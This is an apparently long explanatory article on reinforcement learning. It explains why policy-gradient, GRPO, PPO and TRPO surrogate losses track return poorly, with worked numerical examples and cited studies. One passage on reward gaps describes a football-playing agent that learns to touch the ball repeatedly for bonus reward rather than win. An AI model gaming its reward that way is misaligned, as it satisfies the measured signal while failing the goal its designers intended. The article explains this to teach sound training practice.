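# Why training loss is a poor guide to return in reinforcement learning

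## What a supervised loss measures and what return measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a conversation, and adjusts its behavior to collect more rewards. Supervised learning uses a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as photographs and their labels. Both usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which calculates a number called the loss on a batch of data, works out how each parameter affects the loss, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers it.

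In supervised learning, a falling loss on fresh examples nearly always means the model is improving. In reinforcement learning it may mean very little, because the goal is return, the total reward that the program collects when it acts, and return can stay flat or drop while the loss falls. Murphy (2024), in the book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that these algorithms are much trickier to implement than supervised learning or language modelling, which have stable loss functions that are easy to optimise.

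### States, policies and return

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, gives the standard definitions. A state s is a complete description of the environment at one moment. An action a is what the program does next. A policy is the rule that picks the action. It is now usually a neural network with parameters θ, which gives a probability π(a | s, θ) to each action in each state. A rollout, also called an episode or trajectory, is one run of the policy: a starting state s₀, an action a₀, the next state s₁, and so on. After each action, the environment gives a reward rₜ, which is a single number.

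Return, written R(τ) for a rollout τ, adds up those rewards. The simplest version sums them over a fixed number of steps. The discounted version gives less weight to later rewards:

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 100 instead of infinity. OpenAI points out that practitioners often set out to maximise the undiscounted sum but use a discount factor when they estimate a state's value.

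Chance enters a rollout in two places, because the policy samples its actions and the environment may respond at random. The probability of a whole rollout is therefore a long product:

P(τ | θ) = ρ₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀, θ) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁, θ) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states and P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) is the probability that the environment moves to s₁ after action a₀ in s₀. The objective of reinforcement learning is the average return over the policy's own rollouts:

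J(θ) = Σ P(τ | θ) R(τ), summed over all possible rollouts τ.

In this formula, θ appears only in the probabilities. The return of any given rollout is fixed, so training can only change how often that rollout happens.

A supervised loss has the opposite structure. Write D(x, y) for the probability of meeting an input x with correct answer y, and ℓ for the penalty on one example:

L(θ) = Σ D(x, y) ℓ(x, y, θ), summed over all examples.

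In the supervised loss, θ affects the penalty but not the weights D. For example, if a network misclassifies a photograph of a cat, the error does not change which photograph comes next.

### Cross-entropy is a stand-in too

Supervised learning does not always optimise exactly what people care about. Someone training an image classifier usually wants accuracy, the share of images the network labels correctly. Raising the probability of the right label from 0.55 to 0.56 does not change accuracy, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot use it. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) adds that minimising the error rate directly is computationally hard. Engineers therefore minimise cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label.

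Accuracy and cross-entropy can rank two classifiers differently. Suppose one classifier, choosing between two labels, gives the correct label a probability of 0.55 on every image. Its accuracy is 100% and its cross-entropy is 0.60. Another gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on nine images out of ten and 0.40 on the tenth. Its accuracy is lower, at 90%, but its cross-entropy is better, at 0.14.

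Something similar happens in real training runs. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) followed a network trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes. When the learning rate was cut at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the error rate and the cross-entropy both dropped immediately. Over the rest of training, cross-entropy on the test images rose as the network overfitted, but the test error fell from 29% to 27%. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) explains why the two measures can disagree. Classification error reaches its minimum as soon as the correct label has the highest probability, but cross-entropy keeps falling until that probability is 1. So gradient descent keeps changing a network that already classifies every training image correctly.

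One reason to trust the supervised loss is that it limits the error rate. When a classifier makes a mistake, some wrong label has at least as much probability as the correct one. The correct label then has probability at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy on that example is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. The error rate therefore cannot exceed the average cross-entropy divided by 0.693. For example, an average cross-entropy of 0.069 guarantees an error rate of 10% or less, for any network on any data.

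Theorists have stronger results. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) describes Bayes-consistency, which means that, in the limit, a predictor that nearly minimises the stand-in loss also nearly minimises the real target. Cross-entropy has this property when the search covers every possible function. Real networks belong to a restricted family, and *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* proves bounds that apply to such families as well. Still, of two networks, the one with the lower loss need not have the lower test error, as *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* (2018) acknowledges and the two classifiers above illustrate.

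The other reason to trust a supervised loss is that the data distribution is fixed. Fitting the training data is only an intermediate goal, as the *Dive into Deep Learning* chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning* notes; the aim is accuracy on new examples from the same population. Engineers can easily measure that accuracy by testing the network on examples held out of training. With 10,000 such examples and an error rate near 27%, the standard error is only about 0.4 percentage points. The check fails if the population later changes, for instance when a hospital buys a different scanner, but training the network does not cause that change.

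### Why return needs a surrogate

Return has the same problem as accuracy, but in a worse form. In the smallest possible case, a policy goes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and left otherwise. Going right earns a reward of 1, and going left earns 0. The expected return is then J(θ) = p, which is smooth and has slope p(1 − p) = 0.25 at θ = 0. But if we run the policy once and it goes right, the recorded reward is just the constant 1. Its derivative with respect to θ is zero, so gradient descent on the recorded reward would change nothing. The useful slope comes from the probability of going right, which the reward alone does not contain.

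J is easy to write out and differentiate by hand when there is only one decision. With two actions available at each of 100 steps, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ action sequences, which is too many terms to add up. Each term also contains the environment's probabilities, which Murphy notes are usually unknown. The reward may come from a game's scoreboard, a test that a program passes or fails, or a person's opinion, none of which provides a formula to differentiate.

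There are exceptions when actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint. A common type of policy for these actions computes a mean μ and a spread σ from the state and acts with a = μ + σz, where z is random noise, so the action is a smooth function of θ. If the simulator and the reward are smooth as well, a computer can differentiate through the rollout, but most environments do not allow this.

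Researchers therefore optimise a surrogate, a differentiable objective used in place of return. Some surrogates have the same gradient as return at the current parameters. Others reward accurate predictions of future reward or of the environment's next state, or agreement with an expert's actions. In classification, cross-entropy gives an upper bound on the error rate of any network. Surrogates for return rarely give such a general guarantee, in large part because the data change as the policy changes.

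### A small change of policy can change the data

The state distribution of a policy describes how often the policy visits each state. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a discounted form of it, the occupancy distribution, which counts later visits for less, just as discounted return counts later rewards for less:

d(s) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …]

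The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares of all states add up to 1.

Suppose an environment has three states, A, B and C, and every rollout starts in A. In A and B, the policy advances to the next state with probability p and otherwise waits. Once it reaches C, it stays there and earns a reward of 1 per step. Let the discount factor γ be 0.99, and let q = γp/(1 − γ(1 − p)), the average discount over the time it takes to advance one state. The shares of discounted time spent in A, B and C are then 1 − q, q(1 − q) and q². We compare a policy with p = 0.01 to one with p = 0.05.

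| Chance of advancing | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 24.7 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 14% | 69% | 69.2 |

The two policies differ by four percentage points in A and in B, and not at all in C. Yet the share of C rises from 25% to 69%, because a small difference in each step adds up over many steps.

This is a problem for any loss computed on old data. Suppose a network predicts some quantity in each state, and its predictions are exact in A and B but off by 2 units in C. Its average error is about 0.5 on data from the cautious policy. On data from the bolder policy, the same network's average error is about 1.4, because that policy visits C more often.

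Data are on-policy if the current policy collected them, and off-policy if they came from anywhere else, including human demonstrations and earlier versions of the same policy. Every update changes the policy's parameters θ, so a batch is strictly on-policy only until the first update. Collecting new data after each update can fix this mismatch, but a policy that generates its own training data may stop visiting the states it most needs to learn about.

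### Three different gaps

People who complain that the loss does not match return may mean any of three problems. The problems call for different remedies, so each needs its own name.

A measurement gap exists when the value of the loss does not measure return, even on good data. The clearest case is the loss in policy-gradient methods, which train the policy directly. According to OpenAI's *Extra Material*, which walks through the code for one such method, this loss does not approximate expected return, although its gradient at the current parameters is the right one for increasing return.

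A data gap exists when the loss measures something useful but averages it over the wrong states. The network that errs only in C has this problem, because its error of 0.5 is accurate for the cautious policy but misleading for the bolder one.

A reward gap exists when the reward differs from what people want. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that receives extra reward for making contact with the ball. It might learn to touch the ball repeatedly, backing off each time, instead of trying to win the match. Murphy also reports a 1999 proof that extra rewards are harmless if they take the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any score for states and s′ is the state after s. Let Φ be 1 when the player is touching the ball and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Touching the ball then gives an extra reward of 0.99. Backing off one step later gives −1, which is discounted to −0.99, so the loop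 adds nothing to the return. This remedy works for bonuses added to a correct reward, but it cannot help when the underlying reward is wrong.

Running the policy and adding up its rewards will reveal a measurement gap or a data gap, because the improvement that the loss seemed to show does not appear in the return. Collecting new data with the current policy narrows a data gap but does not change a measurement gap. Neither step reveals a reward gap, because the return is computed from the same flawed reward. The player who touches the ball a hundred times has a high return under that reward, and somebody has to count the goals to notice the problem.

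## The policy-gradient loss: a correct gradient with an uninformative value

The loss in policy-gradient methods has the right gradient at the current parameters, but its value, the number on the training chart, provides almost no information about return.

### Where the gradient comes from

Average return is J(θ) = Σ P(τ | θ) R(τ), and θ appears only in the probabilities. Its gradient is therefore ∇J(θ) = Σ ∇P(τ | θ) R(τ), where ∇ means the slope with respect to each parameter. This sum has too many terms to add up, but sampled rollouts can estimate an average, and a small trick turns the sum into one. Multiply and divide each term by P(τ | θ), and use the fact that ∇P/P is the slope of ln P:

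∇J(θ) = Σ P(τ | θ) × R(τ) × ∇ ln P(τ | θ)

The logarithm also breaks the long product of probabilities into a sum of separate terms. Jamieson, in *lecture 9*, of a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning, points out that the starting states and the environment's dynamics do not depend on θ, so their terms vanish. Only the policy's own probabilities remain:

∇J(θ) = average over rollouts of R(τ) × [∇ ln π(a₀ | s₀, θ) + ∇ ln π(a₁ | s₁, θ) + …]

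This is the REINFORCE method, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It needs no formula for the reward and no knowledge of the environment's probabilities. For example, the earlier policy goes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and earns 1 for doing so. The slope of ln p with respect to θ is 1 − p. At p = 0.5, half of the runs contribute 1 × 0.5 and the other half contribute nothing, so the average is 0.25, which is also the slope of J.

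### The loss in the code

Deep-learning software expects a loss that it can differentiate, so programmers write one that has the right gradient. In OpenAI's teaching code, it is

L(θ) = −(average of w × ln π(a | s, θ) over all the states and actions in the batch)

The weight w is the return of the rollout in which the action occurred. Averaging over steps instead of rollouts changes the length of the gradient but not its direction.

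This formula looks a lot like cross-entropy. Davis and Recht (2025) observe in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that most reinforcement learning for language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model generates the outputs it trains on. The "labels" are whatever actions the policy took, and the weights determine how strongly training reinforces each one.

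OpenAI warns of two ways in which this loss differs from an ordinary one. First, its data must come from the current policy. Suppose the parameters θ_old collected a very large batch. The gradient of the loss at some other θ is then

∇L(θ) = −Σ [P(τ | θ_old) / P(τ | θ)] × R(τ) × ∇P(τ | θ)

At θ = θ_old, every fraction equals 1 and the sum is exactly −∇J. After one update the fractions move away from 1, so the sum gives too much weight to rollouts that have become rarer and too little to those that have become more common. Methods that make several updates on one batch need an additional mechanism to handle this.

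OpenAI's second warning is that the loss does not measure performance, and fresh data cannot fix that. In the left-or-right example, the expected loss on the policy's own data is −p ln p, while return is p. The loss is 0 both for a policy that always goes left, which never earns a reward, and for one that always goes right, which always does. Policies with p = 0.25 and p = 0.5 both have a loss of 0.347, but the second earns twice as much. OpenAI writes that "The loss function means nothing" and therefore advises caring only about average return.

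### Ten samples of two actions

The two problems together can make the loss fall while the policy gets worse. Suppose a policy chooses action A with probability p and action B otherwise. A earns −1 and B earns −2, so the average return is p − 2. At p = 0.5 the policy collects ten samples, five of each action. The loss on this batch is

L(p) = 0.5 ln p + ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, the slope of the loss is 1 − 2 = −1 and the slope of return is +1, so the gradient is correct. A small step also lowers the loss by about as much as it raises return. If p rises to 0.525, the loss falls by 0.027 and return rises by 0.025.

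The agreement disappears further away. The table shows the same ten samples evaluated at four values of p. In the last column, 3 is added to both rewards, so A earns 2 and B earns 1. This raises every return by 3 but doesn't change the ranking of policies.

| Probability of A | Average return | Loss on the batch | Loss with 3 added to both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.99 | −2.31 | 4.61 |
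| 0.50 | −1.50 | −1.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.67 | −1.33 | −1.30 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | −1.01 | −4.61 | 2.31 |

At p = 0.01, the loss is well below its starting value, although the policy almost always picks the worse action. The loss goes to minus infinity as the policy approaches either the worst or the best possible one. OpenAI warns that driving the loss towards minus infinity on a given batch usually ruins the policy. Researchers sometimes call this "overfitting" to the batch, but OpenAI cautions against taking the word literally, because the problem is not generalisation error.

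Adding 3 to the rewards leaves the slope at p = 0.5 unchanged, at −2 + 1 = −1, but changes the rest of the curve. The loss now has a minimum at p = 2/3, so a program that minimised it on this batch would keep choosing B a third of the time. The best policy is p = 1, where the loss is infinite.

### What a baseline does

Practitioners deliberately shift the rewards by subtracting a baseline, usually an estimate of the policy's expected return from the current state. Brunskill (2026), in *Lecture 6* of a Stanford course, shows that any baseline that depends only on the state leaves the gradient correct on average. The probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total. The average of ∇ ln π over the policy's own actions is therefore zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by the baseline, which is constant across actions in a given state.

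The noise in the gradient does change. With rewards of −1 and −2, every sampled action has a negative weight, so each sample lowers the probability of its own action. If the ten samples contain eight A's and two B's, the slope of the loss at p = 0.5 is +0.8, and gradient descent makes A less likely even though A is better. The slope has the wrong sign whenever A comes up seven or more times, which happens in about 17% of batches.

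Subtracting the average return, −1.5, changes the weight to +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the slope is then exactly −1 however the ten samples split. A baseline doesn't usually remove all the noise, as it does in this tiny example, but Brunskill recommends expected return as a nearly optimal baseline in general. The remaining weight estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state.

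The baseline also changes the reported loss. With an even split at p = 0.5, the loss is −1.04 for the original rewards, 1.04 after adding 3 to each reward, and 0 after subtracting the average reward. All three losses are computed for the same policy and have the same gradient.

### Losses that stay near zero

Many programs normalise the advantages by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. They also often replace ln π(a | s, θ) with the ratio π(a | s, θ)/π(a | s, θ_old). The two have the same gradient at θ_old, where the ratio equals 1. The loss there is therefore minus the average advantage, which is zero after normalisation.

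In *Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Ordering in Alloy Nanoparticles*, Elsborg, Hovmand and Bhowmik (2025) trained an agent to swap atoms in a 309-atom particle of silver and gold, with a reward for each drop in energy. They used PPO, a popular policy-gradient method that limits how far the ratio can move. Return rose over training while the policy loss oscillated around zero, and the agent found the known best arrangement for six of eight test compositions. Elsborg and colleagues explain that this loss behaviour is expected when advantages are normalised and ratios are near 1.

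Language-model training often uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and a program or another model scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, a correct answer has an advantage of √(wrong/correct), using the numbers of each in the group. With two correct answers out of eight, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With seven correct, the values are 0.38 and −2.65. The advantages in each group add up to zero, so the loss starts at zero whether the model solves the prompt 25% or 88% of the time.

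A loss near zero often alarms people. In a forum thread called *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a community member examined another user's training log. The final loss of about 0.00002 was almost exactly equal to the KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from drifting from its original version. But the size of the gradient stayed between about 0.06 and 0.12 throughout, so the parameters were changing, although a non-zero gradient doesn't mean the answers were improving.

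The implementation can also change the loss value. The documentation of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* describes a default loss that divides by the total number of tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), so longer answers count for more. Suppose two correct answers have 100 tokens each and two wrong ones have 300 each. The advantages are +1 and −1, and the loss is +0.5. If the lengths were swapped, the loss would be −0.5, even though the success rate is 50% in both cases.

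### When every answer gets the same score

A zero loss can also mean that the model learns nothing from a prompt. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the GRPO loss and its gradient are then zero for every θ. By contrast, a group with mixed results has zero loss only at the current parameters, and its gradient still gives a useful direction for the update.

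The loss curve does not distinguish these cases. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that loss and accuracy can both look stable while the updates have stopped doing anything. Unanimous groups are also common on easy and hard prompts. With eight answers per prompt, the share of unanimous groups is under 1% at a success rate of 50%, 43% at 10% or 90%, and 92% at 1%. A model can therefore run out of useful prompts as it improves, because its answers to the easy ones are all right and its answers to the hardest are still all wrong.

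Zero loss can also be misread as a sign that training has failed. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics. Reward and loss were both zero in 70% of steps, and the run looked so broken that the order to kill it had already been written. Those steps contained only wrong answers, and the model was learning steadily from the rest. Verma adds that a KL penalty or another extra term can keep the total loss changing when the policy term provides no learning signal. The share of unanimous groups is more informative than the loss, and Hugging Face's software logs it.

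### How far to trust a falling loss

The policy loss is used to train the network, and lowering it by a small step on fresh data tends to raise return, as the step from 0.5 to 0.525 did. "The loss function means nothing" is therefore a good warning to a beginner, but slightly overstated. Similarly, minimising cross-entropy tends to raise accuracy, though its value doesn't show what the accuracy is. The policy loss is also worth plotting because a sudden explosion is usually a bad sign.

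Unlike cross-entropy, which bounds the error rate, the policy-gradient loss does not guarantee any level of return, whatever its value. Even when an update improves the policy, the size of the fall in the loss is a poor guide to how much the return rises.

Suppose a robot earns a return of 1 if every movement is accurate to within 0.001, and 0 otherwise. An update cuts its typical error from 0.01 to 0.005. Its loss may well have fallen, but its return is still 0. This can only happen if the loss uses a learned value estimate that rises as the error shrinks. If the loss instead weighted the log-probability of each action by the actual return, every weight would be 0, and so would the gradient.

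### What the updates are really optimising

So far, the gradient has been the trustworthy part. But the programs that people actually run often follow a slightly different direction from the gradient of return. Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examined what happens to the discount factor γ. The correct gradient of discounted return uses γ twice:

∇J(θ) = average over rollouts of the sum over t of γᵗ × ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) × Q(sₜ, aₜ)

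Here Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected discounted return from step t onwards, so it already contains γ. The outer γᵗ gives less weight to later decisions in the rollout. At γ = 0.99, the decision at step 500 counts 0.7% as much as the first. Most programs leave out this outer factor. Nota and Thomas checked all eight policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO, in a popular software library and found that every one omitted it. Only one of the eight original papers mentioned the omission.

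They then proved that for γ below 1, the resulting direction is in general not the gradient of any function. A small example shows why. An agent starts in state 1, where the parameter θ₁ controls whether it moves to state 2. In state 2, θ₂ controls whether it takes the only rewarded action, which earns 1. Let γ be 0, so that only immediate reward counts. The update to θ₁ is always zero, because no action in state 1 earns a reward. But the update to θ₂ depends on θ₁, which determines how often the agent reaches state 2.

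No function has this update as its gradient. If changing θ₁ never changes a function's value, it cannot change the function's slope along θ₂ either. The update is not a gradient because it ignores how the policy affects its own state distribution.

In theory, the consequences can be severe. In another of their examples, the agent must use the same action probabilities in every state. Always choosing the first action would earn 1 immediately and 100 later. But the second action has a larger immediate advantage in a later state, and the update compares the two advantages without accounting for which states each action leads to. Training ends with the agent always choosing the second action, which gives the lowest possible return, with or without discounting. Nota and Thomas used γ = 0 for simplicity, but they argue that similar cases exist at 0.99 when tasks are long. They acknowledge that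 the incorrect version remains popular because it works well in practice, and that nobody knows exactly why.

GRPO avoids this problem, because it gives a whole answer one score and does not discount. What it optimises is still not quite the average success rate. Let p be the model's chance of answering a particular prompt correctly, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting the mean does not change the average gradient, so dividing by the standard deviation gives an average update of

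∇p / √(p(1 − p))

Davis and Recht show that this is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. The result is exact for an idealised version of GRPO that uses the true mean and standard deviation, and approximate for groups of a realistic size. For a single prompt, maximising 2 arcsin √p also maximises p, because one rises whenever the other does. With several prompts, the arcsine changes the trade-offs between them. Suppose one model solves each of two prompts 80% of the time, and another solves the first always and the second half the time. The first model has the higher average success rate, 80% against 75%, but GRPO's objective ranks it lower because its average arcsine score is 2.21 against 2.36.

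Other methods implicitly maximise different objectives. Averaging the gradient over only the correct answers, for instance, comes close to maximising ln p, which gives far more weight to hard prompts. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain success rate. They also note that a flexible enough model would reach the same optimum under all of them, by answering every prompt correctly.

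In practice the choice can matter before training gets that far. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, starting from about 2.5% accuracy. GRPO reached about 74%. Methods that gave extra weight to hard prompts reached about 80%, and one of them did so in three separate runs. When the model started at 30% or 40% accuracy on other mathematics problems, the weighting made no notable difference. They also point out that the arcsine result applies only to right-or-wrong rewards, and that with graded scores GRPO's update is not the gradient of any such objective.

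More weight on hard prompts is not always better. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) analyses a family of objectives that runs from the plain success rate p to ln p and beyond. Under the more extreme objectives, a rare success on a hard prompt produces a large and therefore noisy update. Zheng concludes that the best choice depends on this noise, on how easily training can shift each prompt's success rate, and on the metric used to judge the finished model.

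## Reusing a batch: surrogate objectives and how far they hold

The gradient of the policy-gradient loss correctly estimates the gradient of return only at the parameters used to collect the data. Collecting data is often the slowest part of training, so practitioners like to make several updates from each batch. To do so, they need an objective that stays close to return after the policy starts to change.

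### The exact gain and its usual substitute

In 2002 Sham Kakade and John Langford published an identity for the difference in return between two policies. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) gives it in a convenient form. For an old policy π and a new policy π′,

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d′(s) π′(a | s) A(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

Here A is the advantage under the old policy and d′ is the state distribution of the new policy. The gain is the old policy's advantage, averaged over the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes there. The factor 1/(1 − γ) turns this per-step average into a discounted total.

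To prove this, let V be the old policy's value function. The advantage of an action is the average of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). If we discount these terms and add them up along a rollout of the new policy, every V except the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves the new policy's return minus V(s₀), and V(s₀) averages to the old policy's return.

Nobody knows d′ before running the new policy, so the usual surrogate replaces it with d, the old policy's state distribution, which the batch already samples. In code, this is the average over the batch of the ratio π′(a | s)/π(a | s) times the advantage. The ratio corrects for the change in action probabilities but not for the change in state distribution. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) note in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that the surrogate has the same value and gradient as return at the old policy. A small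 enough step that improves the surrogate therefore also improves return, but this doesn't tell us how small the step must be.

In the earlier environment with states A, B and C, the surrogate objective and the return diverge quickly. The old policy advances with probability 0.01 and has a return of 24.7.

| New chance of advancing | True gain in return | Gain according to the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
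| 0.011 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.02 | 19.4 | 24.9 |
| 0.05 | 44.5 | 99.5 |
| 1 | 73.3 | 2,463 |

The surrogate estimates a return of 124 for the policy in the third row, although no policy can earn more than about 98 in this environment. The estimate is too high because advancing is valuable in A and B, where the old policy spends three quarters of its discounted time, but the new policy soon leaves both for C, where there is nothing more to gain.

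The surrogate ranks the policies correctly in that example, but it can also get the sign of the change in return wrong. Suppose a robot can stay put, which earns 0, or step onto a ledge, where a careful move earns 1 and a careless one earns −10. The old policy steps out 1% of the time and is then always careful. Because one network controls both choices, an update that makes the robot step out every time also makes half of its moves on the ledge careless. The surrogate still weights those moves by the old 1% rate of stepping out, so it predicts a gain of 0.94, but the return falls from 0.01 to −4.50.

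### A guarantee too cautious to use

Schulman and colleagues proved a lower bound on return that holds for any new policy:

J(π′) ≥ surrogate − C × (largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. When the new policy is the same as the old one, the bound equals the return, so an algorithm that maximises the bound at every step can never lower the return.

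The problem is the size of C, which is 4 × 0.99/0.0001 = 39,600 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. A companion version of the bound uses α, the largest share of action probability that the update moves in any state, and subtracts 39,600α² from the surrogate. Since no advantage exceeds 1, the surrogate can rise by at most 200α. The bound therefore stops guaranteeing an improvement when α reaches about 0.005, where the new policy chooses differently in one decision out of 200. The largest improvement the bound can guarantee in one step is about 0.25, in a setting where a reward of 1 per step gives a discounted return of 100.

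Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the step sizes "would be very small" with this penalty. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, drops the penalty and maximises the surrogate within a trust region, a fixed limit on the KL divergence. It also averages the divergence over states, because enforcing the limit in every state is impractical. The original guarantee doesn't hold with either change. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a weaker guarantee, which limits how much return such a step can lose, and reports that these steps usually improve the policy anyway. The bound covers the worst possible environment, and most environments are less adverse.

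### What PPO's clip does and does not prevent

PPO replaces the trust region with a simpler device. For each sample, let r be the ratio of the new probability of the action to the old one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the batch average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where clip moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end. If an action has an advantage of 2, its term grows until r reaches 1.2 and then stays at 2.4, so its gradient becomes zero. If the advantage is −2, the gradient vanishes once r has fallen to 0.8. But if r has risen to 1.5 for this bad action, the minimum selects the unclipped value of −3, and the gradient still works to correct the mistake.

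Some limit of this kind is clearly necessary. Schulman and colleagues tested several objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The clipped objective averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy was far worse than the random one it started from.

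The clipped objective can never exceed the surrogate, and the paper calls it a pessimistic estimate of performance. But it is pessimistic only relative to the surrogate. It still uses states visited by the old policy, so it would also increase if the robot learned to step onto the ledge.

Clipping also doesn't keep the ratios in their range. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, found ratios above 4 on almost all of their benchmark tasks, although the upper limit was 1.2. Clipping removes a sample's own gradient, but the other samples share the same network, and their gradients can still push its ratio further out, as can the optimiser's momentum. In a count of more than a million samples, the overall gradient pushed ratios that were already out of range further out in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) adds that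 a sample with zero gradient does nothing to bring the policy back.

Even when the ratio for a sampled action stays inside the range, the probabilities of other actions can change a lot. Suppose three actions each have a probability of 1/3 and the batch contains only the first. An update could leave the first at 1/3, lower the second to one in a million and raise the third to almost 2/3. The ratio for the sampled action is exactly 1, but the KL divergence is about 4 nats. Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence can be infinite even when the ratio is inside the range.

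*Mirror Learning* (2022) concludes that PPO violates the principle that motivated it, yet stabilises training on a wide variety of tasks. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) gives PPO some theoretical support, concluding that the clipped objective belongs to a broader family of methods with guaranteed improvement, although it does not define a trust region. That result applies to an idealised update, which maximises the objective exactly with the true advantages, whereas a real program takes a few dozen noisy gradient steps.

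### Training on samples weighted by reward

Another way to reuse data is to treat it as supervised examples and give more weight to the ones with high reward. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) traces this method to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997 and by Peters and Schaal in 2007. Its simplest form for language models is to sample many answers, discard the wrong ones and fine-tune on the rest. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as examples.

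The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and it has a real connection to return. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + ln u, with equality only at u = 1. Let u be the ratio P(τ | θ)/P(τ | θ_old) for a whole rollout. If no reward is negative, then

J(θ) = average of u × R(τ) ≥ average of R(τ) × [1 + ln P(τ | θ) − ln P(τ | θ_old)]

where both averages are over the old policy's rollouts. On the right, only R(τ) × ln P(τ | θ) depends on the new parameters, and this is the reward-weighted log-likelihood. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) presents this proof for right-or-wrong rewards and credits the framework to Qin and Springenberg. Because u covers the whole rollout, it accounts for changes in the states as well as the actions, so this is a true lower bound on return.

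The bound is tight only at the policy that collected the samples. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 25% of the time. If fine-tuning raises its success rate to 50%, the bound guarantees only 42%, and if the rate rises to 100%, the bound guarantees only 60%. The loss is therefore safe, but it becomes less informative as the policy moves away from the one that collected the samples. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a remedy that reweights the samples by the probability ratio to tighten the bound.

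The bound has two further limits. A negative reward reverses the inequality, which is one reason these methods discard failed rollouts. The guarantee also applies to the average over all possible rollouts, while a real batch is finite and a network can memorise it.

Even with unlimited data, minimising this loss once does not give the best policy. The earlier example, with ten samples in which A earned 2 and B earned 1, was one round of reward-weighted likelihood. Minimising the loss gave p = 2/3 and raised the return from 1.5 to 1.67, but more training on the same batch with this loss would not raise it further. Sampling again from the new policy and repeating the fit gives p = 4/5, then 8/9, and so on towards 1. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a proof that such rounds converge to an optimal policy, provided every reward is positive and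 the initial policy gives every action some probability.

### Gradients, values and landscapes in real training runs

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) checked how well the theory describes PPO and TRPO in practice. They trained both on the simulated robots Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper, with a small policy network and about 2,000 state-action pairs per update, a standard amount. On Humanoid, the hardest task, TRPO's KL limit was 0.07 nats. With the coefficient of 39,600, the penalty in the lower bound would have been at least 2,772 at that limit, so the bound could not guarantee any improvement in these runs.

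They first froze a policy partway through training and estimated its gradient from ten million state-action pairs, which they treated as the true gradient. They then compared it with estimates from smaller samples, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. At 2,000 pairs the similarity was low, and sometimes zero or negative. It was lower on harder tasks and fell as training went on. One cause may be that pairs from the same rollout are not independent. If rollouts last 1,000 steps, 2,000 pairs come from only two rollouts.

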